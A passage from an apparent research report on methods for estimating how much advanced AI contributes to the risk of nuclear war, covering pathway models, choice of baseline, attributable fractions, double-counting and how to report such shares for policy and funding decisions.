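| The forecaster hardly imagines the baseline | AI's share is about the same whether the baseline removes AI launch authority or all advanced AI |
| The forecaster assumes that AI can only be harmful | The reasons list AI's dangers but no protective uses or substitutes |
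| The forecaster misunderstands conditional probability | The overall forecast lies outside the range of the two conditional ones |

Many experts on nuclear policy have little training in probability. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the Carnegie Endowment's report on its three workshops, says that some participants didn't know what a conditional probability was when they arrived. The organisers explained the idea and practised it with them, but some still struggled.

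### Building the total from pathways

The second method is to break the risk into the ways a nuclear war could start, estimate the risk from each with and without AI, and add up the estimates. Baum and colleagues provide a suitable model, with 14 such pathways in two groups.

Six of the pathways begin with a threat that doesn't involve a nuclear attack. The threat can be a conventional war that a nuclear-armed state fights itself, one in which it only supports another country, or a crisis without a war. Each of these can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The other eight begin when a government wrongly believes that it is already under nuclear attack, perhaps because of a technical glitch, a military exercise or a terrorist's bomb. It then launches what it takes to be retaliation. The yearly rate of nuclear war is:

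rate = (threats per year × chance that one leads to a first strike) + (false beliefs per year × chance that one leads to "retaliation")

The method takes five steps to produce AI's share:

1. List the pathways, and make sure that no war is on the list twice.
2. For the expected world, estimate how often each pathway begins and how likely each later step is, given the steps before it.
3. Go through the same list for the baseline. Change only the numbers that the missing AI or its substitutes would affect, and add any pathways that exist only in the baseline.
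4. Multiply along each pathway, add up the results, and convert the yearly rate into a probability with the formula 1 − e^(−rate × years).
5. Calculate the share from the two probabilities.

Here is a made-up example for the 19 years from 2027 to 2045, with a baseline in which AI stops improving:

| | Expected world | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Serious threats per year | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Chance that a threat leads to a first strike | 4% | 3.5% |
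| False beliefs per year | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a false belief leads to "retaliation" | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear wars per year | 0.0055 | 0.0040 |
| Risk over 19 years | 9.9% | 7.3% |

AI's share of the risk is 1 − (7.3 ÷ 9.9), or 26%. In the no-AI baseline, governments mistakenly believe they are under attack more often because their warning systems are worse, but they also have longer to discover the mistake. A forecaster who gave only the two totals would not record these opposing effects.

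Pathways also let analysts estimate the early steps from history, even though nobody has seen the later ones. Baum and colleagues describe Martin Hellman's 2008 model of a nuclear war between Russia and the United States that grows out of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. Hellman used the historical record to estimate that events which could start such a crisis occur 0.06 times a year and that a third of them do start one. For the next two steps, from crisis to the first use of a nuclear weapon and from there to full-scale war, Hellman could only give a range of 10% to 50% each.

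Multiplying these figures gives between 0.0002 and 0.005 wars a year, or a risk of roughly 0.4% to 9% over 19 years. Even this range is too narrow, because the figure of 0.06 rests on only three events. Baum and colleagues think Hellman should arguably have used ranges for the first two steps too. They give no total for their own model because calculating one would involve too much guesswork.

### How pathway estimates go wrong

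Small disagreements about the probability of each step become enormous when the probabilities are multiplied. At the Carnegie workshops, participants read about imaginary crises in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance of escalation from each threshold to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state. Putting every step at 10% gives a one in 100,000 chance of reaching the last threshold, compared with one in 10 billion if every step is put at 1%.

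The actual answers were even further apart, differing by 20 orders of magnitude for one of the crises with China. If that crisis happened once a second, the first attack on a US state would come after about 11 seconds according to one participant's figures, and after more than 2,000 times the current age of the universe according to another's.

Participants were also surprisingly sure of how an attack on a US state would come about. There were 16 possible routes, and the average participant's numbers implied a 70% to 75% chance that such an attack would come by the route they thought most likely. But participants disagreed about which route that was, with between five and eight different favourites for each crisis, so the pathway estimates are probably too precise.

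A model may also leave out pathways that nobody has thought of. The total would be too low in both worlds, and AI's share would also be too low if most of the missing pathways involved AI. One sign of missing pathways is a total far below the risk the same people give when asked directly. A total far above it suggests that some wars have been counted twice.

Finally, the numbers in the model depend on one another. Baum and colleagues point out that high tension raises all four at once. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, for example, the United States might have provoked a nuclear war by invading Cuba, and Americans also mistook a satellite for a missile heading for Florida. An estimator who thinks AI will make crises more common should therefore also raise their estimate of the chance that a government acts on a false alarm.

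### From two uncertain risks to a range of shares

The share can be much less uncertain than the two risks it comes from, provided the estimator uses the same assumptions in both worlds. In the made-up pathway example, suppose a pessimist thinks that serious threats are twice as likely to lead to a first strike:

| Where the chance of a first strike doubles | Expected world | Baseline | AI's share |
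|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 9.9% | 7.3% | 26% |
| In both worlds | 16.5% | 12.1% | 27% |
| In the expected world only | 16.5% | 7.3% | 56% |
| In the baseline only | 9.9% | 12.1% | −22% |

The pessimist's view of how leaders behave in a crisis applies with or without AI, so it should inform both risk estimates. Including it in only one, as can easily happen when separate teams make the estimates, would badly distort AI's estimated share of the risk.

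The Carnegie workshops offer some evidence that people agree more about relative effects than about totals. The organisers calculated how much a 1% cut in the probability of each step would reduce the chance of an attack on a US state. The steps ranked in a fairly similar order at all three workshops, even though the totals were far apart. However, some of that agreement comes from the measure itself, because most participants thought escalation would pass through the last few steps.

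With a pathway model, an estimator can find the range by simulation. A computer picks a random value for each assumption from its plausible range, calculates the risk in the worlds with and without AI, and records AI's share. Assumptions that AI doesn't affect must have the same value in both worlds each time. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 80% of the recorded shares is a reasonable range to report.

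With a survey, the estimator should first calculate each respondent's share and then take the median, as in the earlier example of Ana, Ben and Carla. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) did the same with their measure of how much forecasters would learn from each question in *Conditional Trees*, a study of how to find informative questions about AI risk. They note that the group's average changes in belief sometimes lead to quite different conclusions.

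The AI policy in the 2024 nuclear survey is a real example of this problem. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 5%, and their median estimate of the policy's relative reduction in that risk was 20%. Multiplying the two gives a reduction of one percentage point, but the median of the experts' individual reductions was half a point.

In the same data, the median expert thought the policy would remove 20% of the risk, and the middle half of the experts gave answers between 4% and 40%. The median superforecaster said 7%, and the middle half said between 2% and 17%. The medians should always appear with these ranges. Two experts had put the risk of catastrophe at zero, so their relative reduction is undefined. An estimator should state how many such answers there are and also report the excess risk in percentage points, which can be calculated even when the share is undefined.

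*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* recommends giving probabilities of nuclear use to one significant figure, or perhaps only to the nearest power of ten. A share of "26%" from the pathway example would be too precise by that standard. It would be more honest to report "about a quarter, and plausibly anything from zero to a half" if the simulation supported that range.

### What can be checked

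Nobody can ever score the baseline forecast. The expected-world forecast isn't much easier to score, because by 2045 there will be only one outcome to compare it with. If there has been no war, forecasts of 1% and 10% will both look reasonable.

Participants in the 2024 nuclear survey also forecast things that would be known much sooner, such as the number of nuclear warheads in 2026, which allows a partial check on their judgment. Accurate answers to those questions show general forecasting skill, though not necessarily the ability to judge a world without advanced AI.

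Williams and colleagues also used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants predict what the median expert will say. Earlier research suggests that people rewarded for this can forecast as accurately as people rewarded for being right, but the evidence is limited and may not apply to such distant events.

The results were also hard to interpret. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the group's forecast of catastrophe gave a median risk of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third, which seems to favour the lower forecasts. But experts who were good at predicting the group's answers about events before 2030 generally gave higher forecasts of catastrophe. A survey could also use reciprocal scoring for the baseline, but this method would reward experts for knowing what other experts believe, even if they were all wrong.

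Another check is whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, eight forecasters said how each of 75 possible developments would affect their estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction. The researchers suggest following up from 2030, when the first questions resolve. If a forecaster said an event would double the risk but barely changes their estimate when it happens, the original answer probably wasn't a considered judgment.

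Forecasters could also practise on comparisons where both outcomes can be observed. For example, an organiser could randomly give half the teams in a crisis exercise an AI adviser, and ask forecasters beforehand how often each half would escalate. The forecasts for the teams without AI could then be scored against what those teams did. A crisis exercise differs greatly from the world of 2045, but a forecaster who regularly misjudges what officers do without an AI adviser is unlikely to judge well what whole countries would do without advanced AI.

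## One forecast under several baselines, and what each share means for policy

A single forecast can give AI anything from 5% to 54% of the risk of nuclear war, depending on the baseline. Suppose a forecaster considers the years from 2027 to 2100 and defines nuclear war as any use of nuclear weapons that kills more than 10 million people within five years. She divides the total into hazards, because these simply add up. All her numbers are made up:

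| Source | Hazard to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Background: everything that doesn't depend on advanced AI | 0.050 |
| AI in nuclear command: harm | 0.010 |
| AI in nuclear command: protection | −0.005 |
| Other military AI: tracking submarines and mobile launchers | 0.012 |
| Other military AI: everything else | 0.008 |
| Civilian and geopolitical effects, such as false information and fear of a rival's lead | 0.025 |
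| Total | 0.100 |

The probability of at least one nuclear war by the end of 2100 is 1 − e^(−0.100), or 9.5%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that AI lowers the risk only through its uses in nuclear command, for example by catching false alarms, and that all its other effects raise it.

Here is the same forecast compared with eight baselines. The shares come from the unrounded risks:

| Baseline | Total hazard | Risk | AI's share |
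|---|---|---|---|
| AI with only its protective uses | 0.045 | 4.4% | 54% |
| No advanced AI | 0.050 | 4.9% | 49% |
| No advanced AI, but risky substitutes | 0.060 | 5.8% | 39% |
| No military AI | 0.075 | 7.2% | 24% |
| Slower AI progress | 0.085 | 8.1% | 14% |
| No AI tracking of submarines and launchers | 0.088 | 8.4% | 11% |
| Only protective AI in nuclear command | 0.090 | 8.6% | 10% |
| No AI in nuclear command | 0.095 | 9.1% | 5% |

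### What each baseline removes

A world without advanced AI has half the hazard of the expected world, but AI's share of the risk is slightly less than half because some futures contain two causes of war. If AI would have led to a nuclear war in 2050 and an old border dispute would have led to one in 2060, a war would still happen before 2100 without AI. The difference between AI's share and one half is small here, but it grows with the total risk.

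AI's share falls to 39% if the baseline includes substitutes for AI, which the forecaster expects to add a hazard of 0.010. The share is 54% if the baseline keeps AI's protective uses, because AI then still catches false alarms but does no harm.

A baseline that removes AI only from armed forces keeps its civilian and geopolitical effects, which make up half of AI's net hazard in this forecast, so AI's share of the risk falls from 49% to 24%. Tracking alone accounts for nearly half of the hazard that the ban on military AI removes.

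In the slower world, advanced AI still arrives long before 2100. The forecaster assumes that the slower pace gives governments time to adapt, which removes 0.010 of the civilian and geopolitical hazard and 0.005 of the hazard from other military AI. If governments did not use the delay to prepare, the share by 2100 would again be close to zero.

The last two rows both concern nuclear command, yet one share is twice the other. *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions* distinguishes an attributable fraction, which compares the total number of cases with and without an exposure, from the proportion of actual cases that wouldn't have happened without the exposure. In this forecast, about 10% of the nuclear wars in the expected world happen only because of AI in nuclear command. If armed forces removed it, those wars wouldn't happen, but others that it now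 prevents would. These others equal about 5% of the total, so the net reduction would be about 5%.

### Which rankings are fragile

The definitions determine part of the order of the shares. A world with only AI's protective uses can't be more dangerous than a world with no AI, so AI's share of the risk is always at least as large against the first baseline as against the second. The definitions also determine the order of the shares for the two nuclear command baselines. The rest of the order depends on the forecaster's numbers.

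Suppose AI turns out to be three times as good at preventing mistaken launches, so that its protective effect is −0.015 instead of −0.005. The expected-world hazard falls to 0.090 and the risk to 8.6%:

| Baseline | Original share | Share with more protection |
|---|---|---|
| AI with only its protective uses | 54% | 60% |
| No advanced AI | 49% | 43% |
| No advanced AI, but risky substitutes | 39% | 32% |
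| No military AI | 24% | 16% |
| Slower AI progress | 14% | 16% |
| No AI tracking of submarines and launchers | 11% | 13% |
| Only protective AI in nuclear command | 10% | 11% |
| No AI in nuclear command | 5% | −5% |

Under these assumptions, taking AI out of nuclear command makes nuclear war more likely, and a ban on military AI reduces the risk no more than slower AI progress does. Both results depend on how well AI catches false alarms, so a forecaster who is unsure about that should be unsure about them too. The risk is still much lower under the three baselines without advanced AI or without its harmful uses than under the others.

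The ranking of tracking above harmful AI in nuclear command is even less secure, because their hazards are 0.012 and 0.010. If the hazard from tracking were 0.009, the order would reverse. A gap that small is not a sound basis for choosing between restrictions.

Changing the background hazard affects the shares but not their order. If it doubles to 0.100, AI's share against the no-AI baseline drops from 49% to 32%, and the other shares fall too. The excess risk falls only slightly, from 4.6 to 4.4 percentage points. People who disagree strongly about how dangerous the world would be without AI can therefore still agree on which restriction would reduce the risk most.

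### Matching the baseline to the decision

*What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2006) argues, as Hernán and Taubman do, that researchers can't interpret an attributable fraction without naming the intervention that would bring about the reduction.

Health researchers use different measures for different decisions. *Prioritisation processes for programme implementation and evaluation in public health* reviewed studies that set priorities. All eight studies that ranked diseases or risk factors considered the burden of disease, and none considered cost-effectiveness. Of the 24 that ranked programmes or policies, 20 considered effects on health.

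For AI and nuclear war, the matches might be:

| Decision | Baseline | AI's share in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How AI compares with other causes of nuclear war | No advanced AI, with substitutes | 39% |
| Whether to join a slowdown agreement | Slower progress on the agreement's terms | 14%, before any effect on trust |
| What rules to set for AI in nuclear command | The rule under consideration | 5% for a complete ban, 10% for a perfect selective rule |
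| Whether to limit AI tracking | AI without that capability | 11% if the limit works completely |

If a foundation compares AI with the collapse of arms control, and assumes that governments would find some replacement for the lost treaties, it should also account for what would replace AI. Comparing the 49% figure for AI, which excludes replacements, with an arms control figure that includes them would make AI look worse than it is.

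A slowdown agreement has effects besides the slowdown. If inspections improve relations between the powers and lower the background hazard by 0.005, the total hazard is 0.080 and the share rises from 14% to 19%. If suspicions of cheating add 0.010 instead, the total is 0.095 and the share is 5%. The speed of AI progress is the same in both cases, so the shares differ only because of these side effects, and negotiators would need to know which is more likely.

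A defence ministry that could perfectly separate harmful uses of AI from protective ones should keep the protective ones, but real rules will make mistakes. Suppose a selective rule removes half of the harm but also loses a fifth of the protection. It cuts the hazard by 0.005 and adds back 0.001, so the share is about 4%, and the rule does slightly worse than a complete ban. The survey by Williams and colleagues includes a selective rule of this kind, under which five nuclear powers would suspend the uses they judged too dangerous.

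A limit on tracking would remove the full 0.012 only if it covered every practical method. A treaty that restricted the analysis of satellite radar but not underwater drones would remove less. The shares of separate capabilities can't be reliably added, so a government considering limits on both tracking and missile defence needs an estimate for the two together.

### Why half the risk doesn't mean half the budget

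A foundation that accepts 49% as AI's share of the risk wouldn't necessarily be right to spend half of its nuclear budget on AI. A sensible budget depends on how much risk the next grant would remove, which could be very different from how much AI contributes. In the example, AI's largest effects are civilian and geopolitical, and it's hard to think of a grant that would stop governments from fearing a rival's lead.

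In health research, *Global burden of 87 risk factors in 204 countries and territories, 1990–2019* calls the avoidable burden arguably more relevant to setting priorities than the attributable burden. It says most studies report the attributable burden because estimating the avoidable burden requires detailed scenarios of future health, and because the two probably rise and fall together. There is less reason to expect them to move together for AI and nuclear war, where the biggest effects may also be the hardest to change.

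What the foundation needs is the avoidable risk per unit of effort. For a campaign to get a policy adopted, this is roughly:

(reduction in risk if governments adopt the policy × increase in the chance of adoption) ÷ cost

Williams and colleagues asked participants for both quantities in the numerator. Participants estimated how much each policy would reduce the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, how likely governments were to adopt it, and how likely they would be if a non-profit group had $500 million to spend on getting it adopted. Besides the AI policy, two others did well: a secure communications network that would let the leaders of all nuclear-armed states talk directly in a crisis, and failsafe reviews, in which each of these states would look for ways that a false alarm, malfunction or human error could lead to nuclear use.

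| Policy | Reduction in risk if adopted | Chance of adoption | Chance with $500 million | Risk removed by the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 0.85 points | 15% | 25% | 0.085 points |
| Failsafe reviews | 0.5 points | 15% | 30% | 0.075 points |
| Suspending dangerous AI in nuclear command | 0.5 points | 20% | 30% | 0.05 points |

The first four columns are the experts' median answers, and the last is calculated with the formula. The median expert thought that the failsafe reviews and the AI policy would each reduce the risk by 20%. If each policy is the baseline for its own share, the two shares are equal. But the same money would remove 50% more risk if spent on the reviews than on the AI policy, because it would do more to get the reviews adopted.

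Superforecasters' medians put the policies in the same order, but the money would remove only 0.008, 0.003 and 0.001 points. Multiplying medians is also a crude method. Williams and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate cost-effectiveness, because the survey treated all catastrophes above 10 million deaths alike, and much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war probably comes from avoiding the rare, very large ones.

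The experts seem to have made a similar distinction. They ranked nine policies, first by how much they wanted each one adopted and then by where they wanted the $500 million to go. The AI policy was in the top three for 39% of them in the first ranking and 52% in the second. The crisis network was still the most popular choice for funding, with 70%.

The best use of extra money also depends on existing spending. Rose Hadshar, who summarised the 2022 tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). Even so, they gave AI the most money when they divided an extra $10,000 between the risks. At the end of the tournament, they also divided $50 billion in a hypothetical world with no existing spending on catastrophic risks, and gave the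 most to nuclear weapons. They may have considered AI risk underfunded at the time. That may have changed since 2022, so the best use of extra money may have changed too.

*Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* (Ruhl 2023), a guide for donors from the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, recommends looking for neglected strategies and for ways to influence government budgets, which are far larger than any foundation's. It gives as an example of such influence the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons. It also stresses how little anybody knows about which measures reduce the risk of nuclear war. An estimate of avoidable risk per dollar will therefore be rough, but it at least addresses the foundation's question.

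### What a 5% share leaves out

AI in nuclear command accounts for only 5% of the risk, but in the same forecast, AI as a whole accounts for 49%. Most of that 49% comes from effects outside nuclear command, which rules on AI in nuclear command wouldn't affect. An official who sees only the 5% figure might conclude that AI isn't much of a problem.

Even within nuclear command, the 5% is the harm from these systems minus the protection they provide. Keeping the useful systems and removing the dangerous ones could reduce the risk by up to 10%, and an official who took the 5% as a reason to leave them all alone would miss that reduction.

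A small share of a large total can also be a large risk, as *Disease proportions attributable to environment* points out for common diseases. Here, 5% of the total is an excess risk of about 0.45 percentage points.

### Counting the same war twice

It seems natural to include a nuclear war caused by AI in estimates of both nuclear risk and AI risk. Each estimate may be fine by itself, but adding them together counts the risk of such a war twice.

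Suppose that, besides its effect on nuclear war, AI has a 3% chance of causing some other catastrophe by 2100. The forecaster's total for nuclear risk is 9.5%. A colleague who works on AI adds the 4.6 percentage points of excess nuclear risk to the 3% and reports a total of 7.6% for AI risk. Adding the two totals gives 17.1%, but that counts the 4.6 points twice, and the risk of a catastrophe of either kind is about 12.5%.

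Published estimates classify these wars differently. The Lancet Commission's list of threats leaves them under nuclear war, while *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts them under AI. The essay estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe related to AGI at about 12%, and half of this comes from causes other than losing control of AI, such as nuclear wars and engineered pandemics that AI makes more likely. It uses this estimate to argue that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, should also consider funding protection against such wars. This use is reasonable, but adding the estimate to a separate one for nuclear war would count some wars twice.

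Forecasters can count the same war twice without noticing. The 2022 tournament's question on nuclear catastrophe covered any deaths that wouldn't have happened without nuclear weapons, whoever or whatever started the war. According to Hadshar, the teams also listed nuclear weapons as one way AI might cause a catastrophe, so a participant could easily have included the same war in both the nuclear and AI forecasts. The organisers avoided part of the problem by asking separately for the total risk of catastrophe from any cause. An estimator who has no separate total should publish the size of the overlap so that readers can subtract it.

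Foundations can also double-count their successes. If a grant keeps a dangerous AI system out of nuclear command and removes half a percentage point of risk, the nuclear team and the AI team may both report the half point. The board would then think the foundation had removed a full point.

### AI policy and the rest of the risk

If advanced AI accounts for 49% of the risk, the other 51% is the risk that would exist if nobody had advanced AI. Governments that have it could still use it, along with arms control and diplomacy, to reduce that 51%. For example, AI that helps inspectors check missile sites might prevent wars whose causes have nothing to do with AI.

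Suppose governments removed all the harm from AI, kept its protective effect in nuclear command, and used AI to verify arms agreements, lowering the background hazard from 0.050 to 0.040. The total hazard would be 0.035 and the risk of nuclear war 3.4%, which is 64% lower than in the expected world. So AI policy could in principle remove more risk than AI adds, although no real policy would work this well.

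AI policy can also reduce the rest of the risk because wars have several causes at once. *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, a Canadian study, notes that heart disease caused jointly by smoking, inactivity and poor diet can be prevented in several ways. Likewise, either better diplomacy or a rule that slows AI-assisted decisions could prevent the war over Taiwan in the earlier example.

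Policies that don't mention AI can also reduce AI's part of the risk. For example, a president who sees a video of enemy missiles leaving their bases could use the crisis network to ask whether it is real.

### Choosing a baseline to suit a conclusion

All eight shares in the original example are correct, so advocates can pick whichever suits them. A campaigner for strict limits on AI could use the baseline that keeps only AI's protective uses and say that AI accounts for more than half of the risk of nuclear war. A company that sells AI to armed forces could say that AI in nuclear command accounts for only 5%. An arms control group worried about losing grants to AI safety could say that about 60% of the risk would exist without advanced AI, once substitutes are included.

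The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey provides a real example of this kind of choice. Its two assigned shares are 67% with rapid AI progress and about 30% with slow AI progress, and either number would mislead readers if reported without its scenario.

People may choose their assumptions in good faith and still favour one side. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some participants in the 2022 tournament were suspicious of research on nuclear winter, the cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Much of it seemed to come from people who had campaigned for arms control. One team added that it was hard to tell whether the campaigning had shaped the research or the frightening results had led the researchers to campaign. When somebody who worries about AI publishes a high share, it will often be just as hard to tell whether the worry influenced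 the estimate or came from it.

Writing down the baseline before making the estimate helps, but readers can't always check that the estimator did so. A better safeguard is to publish a second share, using the baseline a critic would choose. The campaigner for limits on AI would report both 54% and the 39% that allows for substitutes, and explain why the first suits the decision better. An estimator who can't give such a reason has probably chosen the baseline for its result.

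*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* takes a harder line on a related kind of number. But claims without numbers still depend on a baseline. Someone who calls AI "a major driver of nuclear risk" is also comparing the world with some other world, and readers are even less likely to find out which one.

### How to report a share

A complete report of a share fits into one long sentence. Here is a model, with a made-up range:

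> In the judgement of [who, and when], there is about a 10% chance that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by the end of 2100. The chance would be about 6% if AI stopped improving after 2026 for technical reasons and armed forces turned to other technologies, so AI progress after 2026 accounts for about 40% of the risk (plausible range 10% to 60%).

The sentence includes both probabilities because the share alone doesn't show how large the risk is. *So What?*, a framework for judging health research, likewise recommends stating the burden of a disease in absolute terms, such as total deaths, as well as relative to a category. The end of the sentence describes the baseline, including why AI stops improving and what replaces it. The share is rounded because nobody can estimate it to the nearest percentage point.

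An estimate about a policy should name the policy and compare it with what governments are already doing. *So What?* defines preventable burden as the harm an intervention would remove compared with current practice. A ban on AI launch authority, for example, should get credit only for what it adds to existing promises of human control.

When there is only room for a headline, the least misleading summary is probably a ratio, such as "AI progress could make nuclear war more than one and a half times as likely". A ratio is less likely than a share to make readers think that wars or budgets can be divided into an AI part and a non-AI part. When AI lowers the risk, "half as likely" is also clearer than a share of −100%.
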